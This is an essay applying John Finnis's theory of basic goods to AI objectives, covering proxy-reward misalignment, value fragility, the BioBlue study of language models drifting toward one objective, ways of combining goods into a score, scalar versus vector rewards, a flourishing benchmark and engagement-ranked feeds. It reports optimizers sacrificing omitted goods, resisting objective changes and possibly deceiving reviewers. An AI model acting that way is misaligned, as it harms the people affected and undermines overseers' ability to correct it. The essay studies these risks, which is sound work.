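Finnis could not accept the second theorem as a claim about basic goods, because it measures them all by one overall satisfaction, $U$. But the proof of the first theorem doesn't use $U$. It assumes only a shared limit on resources and a proxy that omits something. Someone who thinks life and friendship have no common measure can still accept that, under these assumptions, an AI that maximizes survival will reduce friendship to its minimum.

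The model's assumptions often fail. In the model, more of one attribute always leaves less room for the rest, but human goods often support one another. The resident's first three weekly visits lengthened her life, so the system settled on three visits instead of none. The minimum level of a good can also be high. If the law guaranteed every resident five visits a week, she would get five. A robot that stops work after an afternoon may also not have time to do much damage.

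Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider two remedies. One is to make the robot hold every attribute omitted from the proxy at its starting level, so that any gain in a suitably chosen proxy is a real gain for the person. They admit that this is hard, because there are many things to protect and some of them are unknown.

The other remedy is to let the person replace the proxy or switch the robot off at regular intervals. This isn't enough, since a robot might destroy a great deal of something the proxy omits for a tiny improvement in its score. In that worst case, the person's best option is to switch it off immediately and gain nothing. But if the robot never wastes resources, the person can keep improving the world by always choosing a proxy that scores the attributes that currently have the highest sensitivity. The robot must also change the world slowly enough for people to react, and it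 must not stop them from changing its objective.

A later theoretical paper, *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025), concerns a different mistake, in which designers reward something useful only as a means. Even a small reward of this kind can keep an agent from ever reaching its real goal. Suppose an agent earns 1,000 points whenever it reaches its real goal but must then wait about 1,000 steps before trying again, so that pursuing the goal earns about one point a step. If the designers mistakenly give it 50 points a step for staying in a state that merely leads to the goal, it will stay there. An automated charity with a small reward for the money in its account might likewise never spend any. Finnis calls this fault overvaluing an instrumental good.

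### How much one omission matters

Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Value is Fragile* (2009) argues that omitting a single value can ruin the result. Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, thinks that a future will contain almost nothing of worth unless the goals that shape it inherit human morals reliably and in detail. In one of his examples, a mind with nearly all human values but no sense of boredom might find the best possible experience and replay it until the end of time. He claims that more than one omission could be this disastrous, not that every omission would be.

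Finnis's theory supports a weaker claim than Yudkowsky's. Since each basic good is good in itself, knowledge would still be worth having in a world without friendship. People's lives there would be stunted but not worthless. Two of Finnis's goods, life and practical reasonableness, may be closer to what Yudkowsky has in mind. People must be alive to take part in any good, and if a machine made every choice for them, they would lose practical reasonableness, the good through which they direct their part in all the others.

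*On the fragility of values*, a reply on a discussion forum, argues that values are fragile only while someone is defining them. Once a score $U$ contains everything that matters, adding a small error does little harm. If the error $W$ can vary by at most one unit, the world that scores highest on $W + U$ scores at most one unit lower on $U$ than the best possible world. This is a good answer to the fear that the slightest mistake will be fatal, but it doesn't apply to the nursing home, because leaving friendship out of the score is an error of definition.

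A commenter on the same essay also objects that things can be plentiful even when nobody is maximizing them. The modern world produces a great deal of carbon dioxide without trying to maximize it. Similarly, a survival maximizer might produce plenty of friendships by accident, since patients on a ward get to know one another. But carbon dioxide is a by-product of burning fuel, and a cheaper, cleaner fuel would reduce it. Patients could likewise lose their friendships if the system found that private rooms prevented infection.

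Yudkowsky's argument applies to machines with human goals as well as alien ones. Two people who differed slightly about what makes life worthwhile would each have some reason to fear a powerful machine that maximized the other's values. The argument is strongest for a system that can search an enormous range of possible worlds, and weaker for one that can only adjust visiting hours, because it has far fewer ways to cause a disaster.

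### One good or maximizing

The nursing home system counts only one good, which breaks Finnis's ban on arbitrary preference among basic goods. It also always chooses the option with the highest score, and this largely determines how much harm follows.

Suppose the programmers tell the system to find any plan that gives the resident at least ten years. Both plans do, so it might choose the first on its list. If that plan includes visitors, she keeps her friends only by luck. The system no longer maximizes anything, but it still doesn't take friendship into account. A human manager who chose this way would be just as unreasonable, even if the result were kind.

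Considering only one good is a fault only if there are others. *Practical Reasoning, Human Goods and the End of Man* calls it "much more plausible" that several objectives are desirable in themselves than that only one is. If there were only one, a machine that maximized it would leave out nothing that mattered for its own sake, and Finnis's ban on arbitrary preference among basic goods would rule nothing out.

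Finnis separately objects to maximizing because goods of different kinds cannot be added together. He compares adding them to adding the size of a page, the number six and the mass of a book. His objection applies to machines that try to combine several goods in one score. The survival maximizer avoids it by ignoring every good except life, and years of life can be added.

Finnis's remark that it is irrational to live only for projects with a set end comes closer to fitting the survival maximizer. Read literally, it doesn't fit, because there is always another year to gain and the maximizer can never finish. But his reason for the remark does apply. He says that people who commit themselves to medicine for the sake of life must give up old projects, start new ones and change their habits as circumstances require, with no blueprint to tell them how. A doctor who has spent years keeping patients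 alive may realize that one of them now needs to go home. The survival maximizer can't revise what counts as success, however often it changes its methods.

A fixed score is therefore a fault however many goods it contains. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's second remedy partly corrects this fault, because people keep replacing the objective as they see its effects. They exercise practical reasonableness in choosing each objective, and the robot pursues it efficiently.

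### Language models in long tasks

So far, the programmers have deliberately given each machine a single objective. *BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) tested whether language models given several objectives would drift towards one. It used two small models, OpenAI's GPT-4o mini and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, which are now well behind the strongest systems.

Each model ran each of four text simulations ten times, for 100 steps per run. At every step it received the current figures, the full history, and a separate reward for each objective, and replied with one or two whole numbers. The researchers never combined the rewards into a total, and they designed the simulations so that the balanced behaviour they wanted would earn the best rewards.

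| Simulation | What the model had to do | What usually went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Renewable food | Harvest steadily without depleting the stock | Claude 3.5 Haiku took too much, GPT-4o mini too little |
| One bodily level | Keep it near a target | Very little |
| Two bodily levels | Keep both near their targets | One level rose far above its target |
| Two resources | Divide ten units a step, with diminishing rewards for each resource | One resource received almost everything |

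In one run, GPT-4o mini had to keep two levels near 100. From step 31, with occasional breaks, it added larger and larger amounts to the second level, starting with 15, 20 and 25. By step 99 it was adding 325. At the end, the first level was 3 above its target and the second was 10,978 above. Under the simulation's formulas, adding the 325 units earned 325 points, while the penalty for overshooting was about 110,000 points a step.

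In one run of the two-resource simulation, Claude 3.5 Haiku began with a fairly even division, but from step 11 to the end it gave all ten units to the first resource. It finished with 1,076 of that resource and 154 of the other. It earned 254 points from harvesting, while an even division would have earned about 337. In the last step, it gained less than one point from harvesting and lost 460 for imbalance. Results improved when the researchers added a sentence to the instructions explaining that balance was beneficial, but GPT-4o mini still gave everything to one resource in one run with that sentence.

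Pihlakas and Kuriakose say these failures resemble those of a runaway optimizer, though they don't claim to know the mechanism. The models may fall back on a habit of maximizing when they are uncertain. Their training may have rewarded simple sums, which can make it best to put everything into one objective. Or the models may be copying the pattern of their own recent answers, so that a model that has just written 15, 20 and 25 continues with 30 without pursuing any goal.

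Some of the runs fit copying better than maximizing. In one, GPT-4o mini had pushed a level 210 above its target, and its additions then fell from 10 to 3 in steps of one. A system trying to maximize that level would not have slowed down. In the food simulation, the same model repeated a cycle of harvesting 2, 3 and 4 units while the stock was at its maximum, so it was taking less than it could. Claude 3.5 Haiku gave ten units to the same resource ninety times in a row, which either copying or maximizing would explain.

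The published examples also don't show how common the failures are. Pihlakas and Kuriakose chose them as illustrations and reported no overall rates. In some runs the models behaved well throughout. The paper says models "often" lose track in this way, but the group's follow-up plan, *Black-box interpretability methodology blueprint*, says "occasionally".

Other researchers have found that language models become unreliable in long tasks generally. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls a system's departure from its original objective "goal drift". In *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, Mittal (2026) tested nine models and found that success falls by a constant proportion with each step, so a model that gets each step right 99% of the time completes 100 steps only about 37% of the time. Mittal also found that the number of steps matters more than the amount of text the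 model has to read. This agrees with *BioBlue*, where failures began long before the models' context windows were full.

The simulation's length can't fully explain the *BioBlue* results. The version with one bodily level also lasted 100 steps, and both models mostly succeeded at it. The two levels in the harder version were independent, so a model could have passed by doing the easier task twice. This comparison is the study's best evidence that having several objectives causes problems of its own.

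The evidence still covers only two old models, the same pair as in the paper's February 2026 revision. Three Laws, the research group behind the work, lists later posts on training models with diminishing rewards and on whether models obey orders to give electric shocks, but none that repeat these simulations on newer models.

Simple tests like these can show that a model stops balancing its goals even when the instructions are clear and it has every relevant number. They can't show how often a model running a nursing home would neglect its residents' friendships, because the simulations measure food and bodily readings, and ignoring one of those is not the same as treating friendship as worthless. A closer test would have a model manage both residents' years of life and their visits, and compare its hundredth decision with its first.

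A language model can drift into pursuing a single objective, or it can be instructed to pursue one. *Beyond the greenwash* (2026), a paper on models' ecological decisions, notes that models usually choose to protect life in obvious dilemmas. It warns that the same models may irreversibly destroy living systems when they have to meet a quota or are told to treat one measure as the sole objective. A nursing home manager could give that instruction in a sentence, perhaps after a winter with many infections.

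## Whether an objective with several goods passes the test

The nursing home system's single score depended on one good. Programmers can keep a single score and add terms for the residents' friendships and what they learn. The new system would still choose whatever scored highest, but its score would fall when a resident lost her friends. The way the programmers combined the terms would determine how far it fell and whether anything could make up for the loss.

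### Four ways to divide twelve hours

Suppose the system has 12 hours of staff time a day to divide among nursing, a history class and driving residents to see their friends. Nursing serves life, the class serves knowledge and the driving serves friendship. Assume that each hour yields one unit of its good, and write $x_L$, $x_K$ and $x_F$ for the hours. The programmers give the goods weights of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25. The simplest rule is a weighted sum:

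$$0.40\,x_L + 0.35\,x_K + 0.25\,x_F$$

An hour of nursing always adds 0.40 to this score, and an hour of class adds 0.35. Moving an hour from the class to nursing therefore gains 0.05, however much nursing the residents already have, and moving an hour from driving gains 0.15. The system keeps moving hours until nursing has all 12. Weights of 0.34, 0.33 and 0.33 would give the same result. Friendship can still affect the choice. If a minibus doubled what each hour of driving achieved, driving would add 0.50 an hour and get all 12 hours instead.

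The programmers can avoid this all-or-nothing result by giving each good diminishing returns, for example by taking square roots:

$$0.40\sqrt{x_L} + 0.35\sqrt{x_K} + 0.25\sqrt{x_F}$$

Extra time on a good with weight $w$ now raises the score at a rate of $w/(2\sqrt{x})$ per hour, where $x$ is the number of hours it already has. At the best division this rate is the same for all three goods, since otherwise moving a few minutes from one to another would raise the score. The hours are therefore proportional to the squares of the weights, which are 0.1600, 0.1225 and 0.0625 and add up to 0.3450. Nursing gets $12 \times 0.1600/0.3450$, or about 5.6 hours, the class gets about 4.3 and driving gets about 2.2.

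The system will give up friendship entirely in exchange for enough extra hours. Suppose a donor will pay for three more hours a day if the home stops driving residents to see their friends. The best score under this rule is the square root of the product of the total hours and the sum of the squared weights. With friendship and 12 hours it is $\sqrt{12 \times 0.3450}$, about 2.03. Without friendship and with 15 hours it is $\sqrt{15 \times 0.2825}$, about 2.06, so the system accepts the money and ends the trips.

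A weighted product would make it refuse:

$$x_L^{0.40} \times x_K^{0.35} \times x_F^{0.25}$$

Any plan with no friendship scores zero, whatever else it contains. We can find the best division by taking the logarithm of the score, which turns the product into a sum and keeps the plans in the same order. Time spent on a good then adds to the sum at a rate of $w/x$ per hour, where $w$ is the good's weight and $x$ is the number of hours it already has. At the best division this rate is the same for every good, so the hours are proportional to the weights themselves. Nursing gets 4.8 hours, the class 4.2 and driving 3.0.

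Multiplying the goods has a serious defect too. If a flu outbreak rules out all visits for a month, every plan scores zero, even one in which the nurses stay at home, so the objective gives the system no reason to keep the residents alive. The programmers could add a small constant to each good before multiplying, but then a large enough donation could again lead the system to sacrifice the friendships.

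The last rule ignores the weights and makes the smallest share as large as possible:

$$\min(x_L,\, x_K,\, x_F)$$

Whenever one good has less than the others, moving time to it raises the score, so each good ends up with four hours. Five extra hours each for nursing and teaching, making the division 9, 9 and 4, would not raise the score. The rule also gives the most time to whichever good is hardest to achieve. If the residents' friends lived so far away that an hour of driving yielded only a tenth of a unit of friendship, driving would take 10 of the 12 hours, leaving one hour each for nursing and the class.

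Finnis's four faults are leaving a basic good out of account, arbitrarily discounting one, arbitrarily exaggerating one, and overvaluing something that is not a basic good. The rules avoid different ones:

| Rule | Hours for life, knowledge, friendship | Fault it avoids | Fault that can remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 12, 0, 0 | Leaving a good out of the formula | Exaggerating one good until the others get nothing |
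| Weighted square roots | 5.6, 4.3, 2.2 | Exaggerating a good because of a slightly higher weight | Giving up a whole good for enough of the others |
| Weighted product | 4.8, 4.2, 3.0 | Giving up any good completely for more of the others | Discounting life when another good is missing |
| Smallest share | 4, 4, 4 | Ranking one good above another | Discounting gains in every good but the scarcest |

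Programmers could add a term for the home's profits to any of these formulas, so none of the formulas prevents them from overvaluing something that is not a basic good. The formulas also don't show where their weights came from. A weight of 0.40 for life might have been chosen because these residents are frail and want more nursing, or because a programmer believes life is worth more than friendship. The system would behave identically in both cases, but only the programmer's belief would break the second requirement.

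### A number that records choices

New natural lawyers would object to all four rules before looking at any results. Each rule turns life and friendship into one number, and Finnis denies that they have a common measure. In a passage Koons quotes, Finnis calls the instruction to maximize net good "senseless", because "good" has no definite meaning that would allow the calculation.

The rules differ in the kind of common measure they need. If the programmers recorded friendship in minutes instead of hours and left the weights alone, the weighted sum would count it sixty times as heavily and give all the staff time to driving. The weighted product would still give the same division, because the change multiplies every plan's score by the same amount. It needs no shared unit, but it still sets a rate of exchange, because a 1% loss in life cancels a gain of about 1.6% in friendship. The smallest-share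 rule does need a shared unit, because the shares must be compared to find the smallest.

Koons answers the objection by distinguishing a number that represents people's choices from one that grounds them. A number represents choices if people choose as though they were maximizing it. It grounds them if the choices are rational because they maximize it.

Decision theorists since Frank Ramsey and Leonard Savage have argued that rational choices must at least be representable by numbers. Otherwise people can make choices that together defeat their own aims. For example, someone might pay 60 cents for a ticket that wins a dollar if it rains tomorrow, and another 60 cents for a ticket that wins a dollar if it doesn't. Each bet may look attractive, but together they lose 20 cents whatever the weather. Koons accepts that such arguments give people a practical reason to adopt some permissible weighting.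 He sees little or no reason to think that one correct weighting lies behind all rational choices, and notes that new natural law already allows people private scales.

On this view, the residents could discuss what they want from the home and settle on weights of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25. Giving friendship 0.25 would be a decision about staff time. It wouldn't imply that friendship is worth five-eighths as much as life.

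The answer works better for people than for an optimizer. The residents choose first and the number describes what they chose, but the optimizer starts from the number and applies it to cases they never discussed, such as the donor's offer. Whether the number still only represents choices then depends on how the staff respond to an unwelcome result. It does if they conclude that the formula misrecords the residents' priorities and correct it. If they instead tell the residents that the outings must stop because they lower the score, they are treating the number as a ground for choosing.

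A single score may also imply a more exact trade-off than anyone has chosen. A resident torn between visitors and isolation might still be torn if isolation offered her another week of life, but if the two plans had equal scores, the extra week would put isolation ahead. The programmers could allow for this by calculating the score with a range of weights and asking her whenever different weights favoured different plans.

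### One life and many lives

The weighted product is zero whenever any one good is zero, but Finnis does not forbid a person to go without one of the goods. Suppose a retired astronomer wants no visitors and splits her 12 hours equally between nursing and books. The product gives her day a score of zero, the same as if she were dead. A system that applied this rule would press company on her or treat her whole life as worthless.

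The rule fits better when a system manages many people's lives. If the home ended all transport, it would close off friendship for residents who had never chosen to give it up, and it would be making what Finnis calls no reasonable allowance for a good. The programmers could therefore score which goods the home leaves open to residents rather than which goods each resident takes part in. The astronomer's day would pass as long as she could have visitors if she changed her mind.

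They would have to apply this score to each resident separately, because the total for the whole home could be high even if five sociable people had all the outings. They would also have to check that the opportunities were real, since a bus that leaves at five in the morning gives residents no practical chance to see friends. A high score would show only that the home had not prevented residents from flourishing.

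### Whether one reward is enough

AI researchers have also argued about single scores. In reinforcement learning, the reward is usually a scalar, meaning one number at each step. The alternative is a vector reward, which has one number for each objective.

In *Reward is enough*, Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) propose that all the abilities associated with intelligence could arise from maximizing a single reward in a rich enough environment. A squirrel that minimizes hunger has to recognize nuts, remember where it buried them, and mislead other squirrels about where they are. A kitchen robot rewarded only for cleanliness might learn enough language to predict the next mess, and enough about people to persuade children to make less mess. The researchers offer this as a conjecture and give no guarantee about how quickly such a system would learn.

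"Reward Is Enough" offers a hypothesis about abilities, not about which rewards are good to pursue. It suggests that many different rewards would produce similar abilities, so intelligence "may often be orthogonal to the goal that it is given", which is close to Bostrom's orthogonality thesis. Its example is a system that earns one point for every round pebble it collects. To do well, the system may have to understand tides, persuade people to help, quarry and shape new pebbles, or build a corporation.

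In *Scalar reward is not enough*, Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) say the pebble collector is strikingly similar to the paperclip maximizer. They grant that a scalar reward could be enough for learning, imitation and the beginnings of language. But they think social life involves conflicting aims from the start, as when someone wants to persuade a friend without losing their trust. They add that animals don't seem to have a single overall reward. The brain values food more as hunger rises and water more as thirst rises, so the relative value of the two keeps changing.

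Silver and colleagues say that a scalar reward can represent a weighted combination of objectives, and they treat learning with several objectives as a special case. Vamplew and colleagues reply that a scalar reward is the special case, since it is a list of rewards with only one entry. They also point out that a weighted sum can never select certain reasonable compromises.

The nursing home can illustrate this. One plan yields 10 units of life and 1 of friendship, another yields 1 and 10, and a compromise yields 5 of each. If life has weight $w$ and friendship has weight $1-w$, the scores are:

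$$1 + 9w, \qquad 10 - 9w, \qquad 5$$

Whatever $w$ is, one of the two lopsided plans scores at least 5.5, so the compromise never wins, even though neither lopsided plan beats it on both goods. If the two goods are multiplied instead, each lopsided plan scores 10 and the compromise wins with 25. Since the product is also a single number, the example counts against weighted sums but not against other ways of combining the goods into one score.

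Vamplew and colleagues' example of a lexicographic order does count against every single score. Such an order might compare plans on life first, and consider friendship only if they tie exactly. No single score can represent this order when the goods can vary continuously. Finnis rejects this sort of fixed ranking among basic goods, but it could be more useful for moral limits. A designer might want a system to rule out wronging anyone before it compares benefits, so that no benefit, however large, could justify a wrong.

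Timing is another difficulty. If the nursing home's system received the weighted product as a reward at the end of each day, a Sunday spent entirely with friends would earn nothing, even in a month that included plenty of nursing and study. The programmers could instead give one reward at the end of the month, as DeepMind's AlphaZero received its only reward at the end of each board game. They would still have to decide whether to look for balance over a month, a year or a whole life.

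Much of the case for vector rewards is practical. A system that learns about each objective separately can adapt quickly when priorities change. It can also report which objective it gave up for which, whereas a system with only a scalar reward can report little more than that its action scored highest. Vamplew and colleagues also want systems to detect unfamiliar trade-offs. They imagine a parrot loose in an automated factory whose software has never had to weigh an animal's safety against production. If there is time, the software should ask a responsible person or shut down safely.

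Vamplew and colleagues propose a cycle in which the system works out the best plan for every way of weighing the objectives, selects one, and has people review the results. In a nursing home, residents could compare several ways of dividing the 12 hours before anyone fixed the weights. This would keep the numbers in the role Koons allows them. It wouldn't guarantee safety, and they admit that a superhuman system might deceive the people reviewing it.

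The two papers conflict less than their titles suggest. A single reward could be enough to make a system clever, as Silver and colleagues argue, and still be a poor way to make it considerate, as Vamplew and colleagues argue. *Scalar reward is not enough for aligned AGI* (Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley, 2022) restated the reply with general AI in mind, but the practice of adding objectives together continues.

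*Beyond Outcome Rewards* (2026) gives a recent example from the training of search agents, which look up information to answer questions. The reward is a score between 0 and 1 for the answer, plus a quarter of another score between 0 and 1 for progress in finding the right material. A perfect answer therefore always beats a worthless one, but an answer that scores 0.7 after a perfect search earns 0.95, more than one that scores 0.9 after a useless search. The researchers chose the weight of 0.25 after trying several on saved runs, partly to see how often the bonus reversed the order of two answers. This is a sensible way to tune a search tool, but it relies on having correct answers to compare against, so nobody could check a weight for friendship in the same way.

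### A benchmark for flourishing

Hilliard, Jagadeesh and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Alignment with Human Flourishing*, used a version of the weighted product to grade language models. Their Flourishing AI Benchmark has 1,229 questions on seven dimensions of a good life: character, relationships, happiness, meaning, health, finances and faith. Some questions have right answers and come from exams and older tests. Others ask for advice, and language models acting as experts grade the answers. These judges also grade each answer on any other dimension it touches, so advice about retirement savings can earn marks for relationships if it suggests talking to the family.

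The overall score is the geometric mean of the seven dimension scores, which is a weighted product with equal weights:

$$(s_1 \times s_2 \times \cdots \times s_7)^{1/7}$$

Each dimension's score is itself the geometric mean of the scores for questions with right answers, advice on that dimension, and advice on other dimensions that also touched on this one. Hilliard and colleagues chose this method so that strength in one area could not hide weakness in another.

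Hilliard and colleagues tested 28 models, all since overtaken by newer ones. The models scored between 44 and 72 out of 100, and none reached the target of 90, which Hilliard and colleagues call "somewhat arbitrary". OpenAI's o3 came first, with 88 for finances, 87 for character, 83 for health, 79 for relationships, 68 for happiness, 66 for meaning and 43 for faith. The ordinary average of those figures is 73, so using the geometric mean lowered o3's overall score by less than two points for its weakness on faith. The penalty is large only when a score is very low. If o3 had scored 10 for faith, its geometric mean would have been 58 and its ordinary average 69.

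The same rule can magnify a flaw in one measurement. On character, GPT-4o mini scored 85 for its advice but only 6 on the questions with right answers, which all came from a single existing test of moral scenarios. Its overall score for character was 34. Across all the models, the averages were 87 for advice and 32 for the test. A developer training a model to raise its flourishing score might gain most by teaching it to pass that test.

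Finnis would recognize about half of the list. Health, relationships and faith roughly match life, friendship and religion, and character overlaps with practical reasonableness. Knowledge, play and beauty have no dimension of their own. Happiness, so far as it means feeling good, is what he calls a secondary good. Finances are instrumental, as Hilliard and colleagues accept, but the geometric mean treats them the same as relationships, and a model that scored zero on finances would score zero overall. The benchmark guards against neglecting a dimension but comes close to overvaluing an instrumental good.

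Most of the list comes from Tyler VanderWeele, who directs Harvard's Human Flourishing Program. He regards religious community as a pathway to flourishing, not a component of it. The benchmark's creators added faith as a separate dimension, citing research by the Barna Group, which studies faith and culture. Gloo, the company that directed the work, builds data and AI tools for faith-based and mission-driven organizations, according to Axios' *Boulder-based Gloo evaluates AI on faith values* (2026). Gloo's customer base doesn't make the addition wrong, and Finnis also lists religion, but the models did worst on faith.

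Gloo also runs a version that grades answers from a Christian worldview. Gloo's *Flourishing AI Initiative* reports that none of 36 models scored above 78 on it in June 2026, and that the average faith score was 50. Gloo's *FAI Insights Report* (2026) finds that models score lower on this version than on the general one, so results under the same seven headings depend heavily on who writes the marking scheme. An answer that helped someone reason carefully to an agnostic conclusion could serve what Finnis means by religion, but would probably score badly on the Christian version.

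### Many values in words

Developers can also list many values in a written document without assigning numbers to them. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models (2026) and OpenAI's Model Spec are examples. *Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026) describes a method called Constitutional AI, in which a model criticizes its own answers against written principles and developers use the results to train it.

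A written description of the goods fits Finnis's second requirement, the ban on arbitrary preference among basic goods, better than numerical weights do. It can state that friendship is good in itself, that a resident may still choose to live without it, and that nobody should treat it as worthless, without specifying how many minutes of friendship equal an hour of nursing.

Words can also express reasons, which numbers leave out. In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) criticize preference lists for recording what people chose but not why. Someone who puts a career before relationships looks the same on such a list whether the cause is ambition or social pressure. A formula that counted hours would likewise give the shy scholar and the contemptuous one the same score.

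But Edelman and colleagues also criticise written values when nothing specifies what a value is or how values relate to one another. Slogans can come to dominate such a document, and vague principles fail in new situations, so developers have to keep patching them. One of their examples is an AI moderator that bans members of a minority for reclaiming a slur. They favour "thick models of value", which would record how values support one another and separate lasting values from passing wants. An assistant built this way might find that a user who asks about health wants vitality and joy, not the longest possible life. A nursing home system that had checked what its resident wanted from her health might never have treated isolating her as an option. Edelman and colleagues concede that these models are still mostly theoretical, with few working examples.

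A document with many values doesn't guarantee that a model will act on all of them. In the *BioBlue* simulations, models with several objectives and clear instructions still sometimes put all their effort into one objective. Training can also reduce written principles to a single score if developers reward a model using one overall grade for how well it follows them. To find out whether a model ignores a good, developers have to watch what it does when the goods conflict.

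Laukkonen and colleagues, who include researchers at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, want AI systems to actively support flourishing as well as avoid harm, and want individuals and communities to decide what flourishing means for them. They warn against systems that "treat well-being as a single objective to maximize", though they write of "maximizing human flourishing" in their abstract. They worry mainly about paternalism. A user may authorize a system to hold her to her long-term aims, or may prefer one that simply follows instructions, but the developers should not make that choice for her.

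Finnis would welcome much of this, but he would disagree that people decide what the basic goods are. Laukkonen and colleagues also reject simple relativism, but they leave most of the authority with users. The difference would show if a user told an assistant that friends are a waste of time and asked for a schedule with no room for them. Under Finnis's requirement, the assistant could draw up the schedule, because the user may have good reasons to work alone, but it could not tell her she is right about friends.

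## Task-specialized AI systems

Developers often build an AI system for one job and leave every other good to somebody else. The Vatican's *Antiqua et Nova* (2025), a note on artificial and human intelligence, calls such systems "narrow AI" and gives translating languages, predicting the path of a storm and classifying images as examples. A chess engine is narrower still. It gives no weight to friendship or health, and it would choose the same moves even if its owner had been playing for three days without sleep.

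### Whom the requirement binds

Finnis addresses his second requirement, the ban on arbitrary preference among basic goods, to people who choose how to live. He thinks people can call themselves free and responsible mainly because they choose between commitments, and between projects that carry them out. Lyons points out that Finnis's inquiry concerns actions "initiated by free choice".

A chess engine compares moves, but it has no life to plan and no opinion of friendship. The usual test of whether someone may concentrate on one good is based on their capacities, circumstances and tastes, so it can't be applied to the engine. The same is true of a program that predicts the shape into which a protein will fold. The program cannot despise music, though a biochemist who uses it might.

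Finnis also forbids people to act as if a basic good were not real, and a machine could arguably do this without having any opinions. But a choice can treat friendship as worthless only if friendship is at stake in it. No move on a chessboard ends a friendship or leaves anyone lonely, so the chess engine does not treat friendship as worthless by ignoring it. The automated nursing home can, because its choice between visitors and isolation decides whether a resident sees her friends.

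The engine is therefore narrow in the way a thermometer is. A thermometer only measures temperature, whereas a fanatic could pursue other goods but refuses to take them seriously. People can still misuse a thermometer's reading, for instance by sending a crying child to school because the child has no fever, without asking what is wrong.

### Art and prudence

In *The Distinctions Among the Intellectual Virtues*, part of the *Summa Theologiae*, Aquinas distinguishes art (meaning any craft), which is right reason about things to be made, from prudence, which is right reason about things to be done. Finnis identifies prudence with meeting his own requirements of practical reasonableness.

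The value of a craft lies in its product. Aquinas says that it makes no difference to a geometer's proof whether the geometer is cheerful or angry, and that a craftsman is praised as a craftsman for the quality of the work, not the will behind it. Prudence, however, requires a person to want the right ends, so someone who plans brilliantly for a bad end is not prudent.

Aquinas thinks a craftsman who makes a mistake on purpose deserves more praise than one who makes it unwittingly, because the first still has the skill, but that in matters of prudence the deliberate mistake is worse. A chess engine that plays bad moves on its beginner setting is not defective, because its programmers intended those moves. But a nursing home manager who knowingly cuts residents off from their friends is worse than one who failed to foresee the effect.

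Aquinas adds that an art gives someone the ability to do good work but does not ensure that they use it well. A craftsman also needs a good will for that, and justice inclines him to work reliably. A locksmith can use the same skill to help a householder or a burglar. Likewise, a protein predictor's accuracy is a reason to trust its predictions, but not a basis for deciding which proteins to study or what to do with the results.

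The comparison isn't exact, since Aquinas is describing a virtue of human minds, and a chess engine is more like a craft than a craftsman. A locksmith can stop when he realizes that he is opening a stranger's door, but the engine has only its skill. The people who build it, sell it or switch it on therefore have to answer every question about its good use.

Those people can be good at their own jobs and still lack prudence. Aquinas says that someone who deliberates well about sailing can be called a prudent ship's captain, but that being prudent absolutely requires deliberating well about a whole life. An engineer who knows how to make a product more popular may be prudent only in the captain's sense.

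### What designers and deployers owe

Finnis has written about the spring gun, an older device that did harm while its owner was elsewhere. Some landowners in early nineteenth-century England used these shotguns, which fired when someone touched a tripwire, to keep out trespassers. Neither Finnis nor Lyons blames the gun, but they disagree about what the landowner intended. Finnis argues that a landowner who set one, even as a deterrent and with clear warnings, "conditionally, but really" intended to kill or seriously injure. Lyons replies that such a landowner might have intended only to deter, though he accepts that the killing could still be wrong.

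Lyons's reply is useful because designers of narrow software rarely intend to damage the goods they leave out, but can still be at fault for what they failed to consider. For these designers, the second requirement means choosing the narrow aim for good reasons and considering how it affects other goods.

A laboratory could justify building a single-purpose protein predictor under Finnis's ban on arbitrary preference among basic goods. Its scientists want to understand diseases, which serves both knowledge and life, and they limit the program to one job because that makes its errors easier to find. Finnis accepts cost-benefit analysis for comparing ways to reach a definite objective, so they may choose whichever method predicts best. They should also ask whether anyone could use the predictions to make a poison. If they had built the program because they thought everything except biochemistry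 was a waste of public money, their reason would violate the ban, even though the program would be the same.

Asking has to be more than a formality. Lyons quotes Boyle, who says that in fully reasonable deliberation people consider all the effects on basic goods, and don't just note them "theoretically". A team that lists loneliness as a risk, then designs the nursing home system exactly as it would have anyway, has only noted it. The team also has to ask again after release. The Vatican note says AI's effects are not always predictable at the start, and recommends judging each use in its own context and responding as its effects become clearer.

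How much designers owe the people their systems affect depends partly on whether those people are in their care, since Finnis judges statesmen and parents most severely. A chess app's customers can close it and do something else, but a nursing home's residents depend on whoever sets the visiting hours, which puts them much closer to the position of a child or a ruler's subject. Many of the most widely used systems fall somewhere between these two cases.

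### Feeds that rank by engagement

Social media companies commonly choose which posts to show by predicting engagement, meaning what people will click, share, reply to or linger over. In April 2023, Twitter (now X) was predicting ten kinds of engagement for each tweet. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023), Milli, Carroll and colleagues tested how these predictions affect which posts users see.

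Over two weeks in February 2023, researchers recruited 806 Twitter users in the United States. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that the ranking algorithm would have shown each person, and hid them during collection. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then saw both sets mixed in random order and answered questions about what each author seemed to feel, how the tweet made them feel, and whether they wanted to see tweets like it. Comparing the two sets separates the algorithm's effect from the effect of people's choices about whom to follow.

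The researchers expressed each difference in standard deviations, a unit based on how much the answers varied for the chronological tweets. Positive numbers mean the algorithm's selection scored higher.

| What the researchers measured | Difference |
|---|---|
| Anger that authors expressed | +0.47 |
| Anger that authors expressed, political tweets only | +0.75 |
| Partisanship | +0.24 |
| Hostility to the reader's political opponents or allies | +0.24 |
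| Readers' own anger | +0.27 |
| Readers' own happiness | +0.12 |
| Readers' opinion of their political opponents | −0.17 |
| Whether readers wanted such tweets | +0.06 |
| Whether readers wanted such tweets, political only | −0.18 |

The algorithm selected angrier and more hostile tweets, and people valued the political tweets it chose less than the newest ones from accounts they followed. Yet Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the site with the algorithm than without it. Engagement was therefore a poor guide to what people said they wanted from political tweets.

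These results don't establish that ranking makes people hate one another in the long run. The study recorded each person's reaction at only one point in time, and its participants were younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users generally. Milli and colleagues also describe experiments on Facebook and Instagram that found no significant effect on hostility between political groups after two weeks to three months. Those experiments could not detect whether ranking changes what people write.

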